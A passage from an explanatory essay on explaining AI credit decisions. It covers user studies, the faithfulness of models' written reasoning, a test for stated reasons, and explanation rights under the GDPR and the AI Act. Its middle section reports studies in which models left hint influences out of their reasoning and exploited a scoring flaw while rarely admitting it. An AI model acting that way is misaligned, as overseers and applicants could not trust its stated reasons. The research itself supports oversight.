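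*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, seems more favourable to explanations. It found that AI help improved human performance more in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). But it compares people using AI with people working alone, and studies with and without explanations may differ in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Haag compares explanations with predictions alone, which is better evidence of what explanations add. *AutoAnalysis* also found that, on average, people working with AI did not outperform the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

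Feedback may help people benefit from an AI's explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier set of experiments and found that most gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. In experiments with explanations, telling people whether the decisions had been right was associated with better joint performance, by about 0.60 standard deviations. The interval ran from 0 to 0.94, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and still found no benefit from explanations over confidence scores, so feedback may help in some tasks but is not always enough.

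Feedback is also harder to get in a bank than in an experiment. It may take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and the officer never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. The bank could partly make up for this by giving her the network's error rates for different kinds of applicants, calculated from past loans. She would then know something about the network's general behaviour before she handles her first case. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) points out that local explanations become available only once someone is using the system.

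### Explanations that a model writes itself

Many people now get explanations from the model itself. Chatbots give reasons for their answers when asked, and reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. This text is easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it may not describe what produced the answer.

Such reasons can convince readers even when they are unrelated to the model. For its exam questions, Bansal's group used short arguments written by people as the explanations, including arguments for wrong answers. These did not describe the AI's computation, but they still made participants less accurate when the AI was wrong.

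In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most of these cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

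The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of these settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR repeated the test with hints that the model had to work through before using them, and the model's written reasoning nearly always revealed what it was doing. Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Newer models can still leave simple influences out of their written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the reward for even numbers in the experiment by Fraser-Taliente's group.

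One can test a stated reason by using it to predict other answers. Suppose a bank's chatbot says that it recommended refusing an application because the income was below €30,000. If this is the real reason, changing the applicant's job title should make no difference, while raising the income above €30,000 should at least help. The officer can try such changes and calculate

precision = (predictions that match the model's answers) / (predictions that the reason allows)

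If the reason allows ten predictions and six are correct, its precision is 60%. A vague reason, such as "the overall profile was weak", allows hardly any predictions, so it is almost impossible to refute and doesn't help the officer with the next application.

The hint experiment is a test of this kind. If a model's stated reason for choosing option B is a fact about chemistry, the reader would expect it to choose B without the hint too, but the researchers knew that it had chosen a different option when the hint was absent.

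Correct predictions do not prove that the stated reason is the cause. A model might rely on an applicant's postcode but usually behave as if it used income, because the two are often correlated. A reason that predicts well may still be good enough for an officer who handles similar applications. Her predictions would become less reliable if the bank began lending in a city where postcodes and incomes were related differently.

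### What European law gives the applicant

The refused applicant cannot run such tests because he has no access to the network. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested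 that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

When a language model makes the decision, a plausible reason that it writes afterward would not meet the "actually applied" standard if something else had determined the result. The ruling does not specify how a company should establish which principles a neural network applied, and perhaps nobody can fully answer that for a large network.

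The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on an AI system's output, such as a refusal by the loan officer. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness checks. The applicant can ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and he believes that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

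Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so the earlier one applies to credit checks. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, applicants may not get much use from it before then.

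Both rights entitle the applicant to an explanation of one decision, but not to information about how often the network is wrong or how it treats other people. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, distinguishes such explanations from the Act's requirements for technical documentation, user manuals and human oversight, which concern the whole system. It compares the information about the system to a medicine's leaflet on dosage and side effects.

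Regulators and courts have to assess information that the applicant cannot see. For example, if a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the ruling in C-203/22 requires it to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

Regulators also have to look for unfair patterns across many decisions. Suppose the bank's network approves applicants from most districts if they earn at least €30,000, but those from one district only if they earn at least €35,000. An applicant from that district who earns €32,000 could be told, correctly, that he would have been approved if he earned €35,000. He couldn't tell from this explanation that someone with his income would have been approved in most other districts. A regulator could find out by comparing decisions across districts or by running the network on the same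 application with only the address changed.
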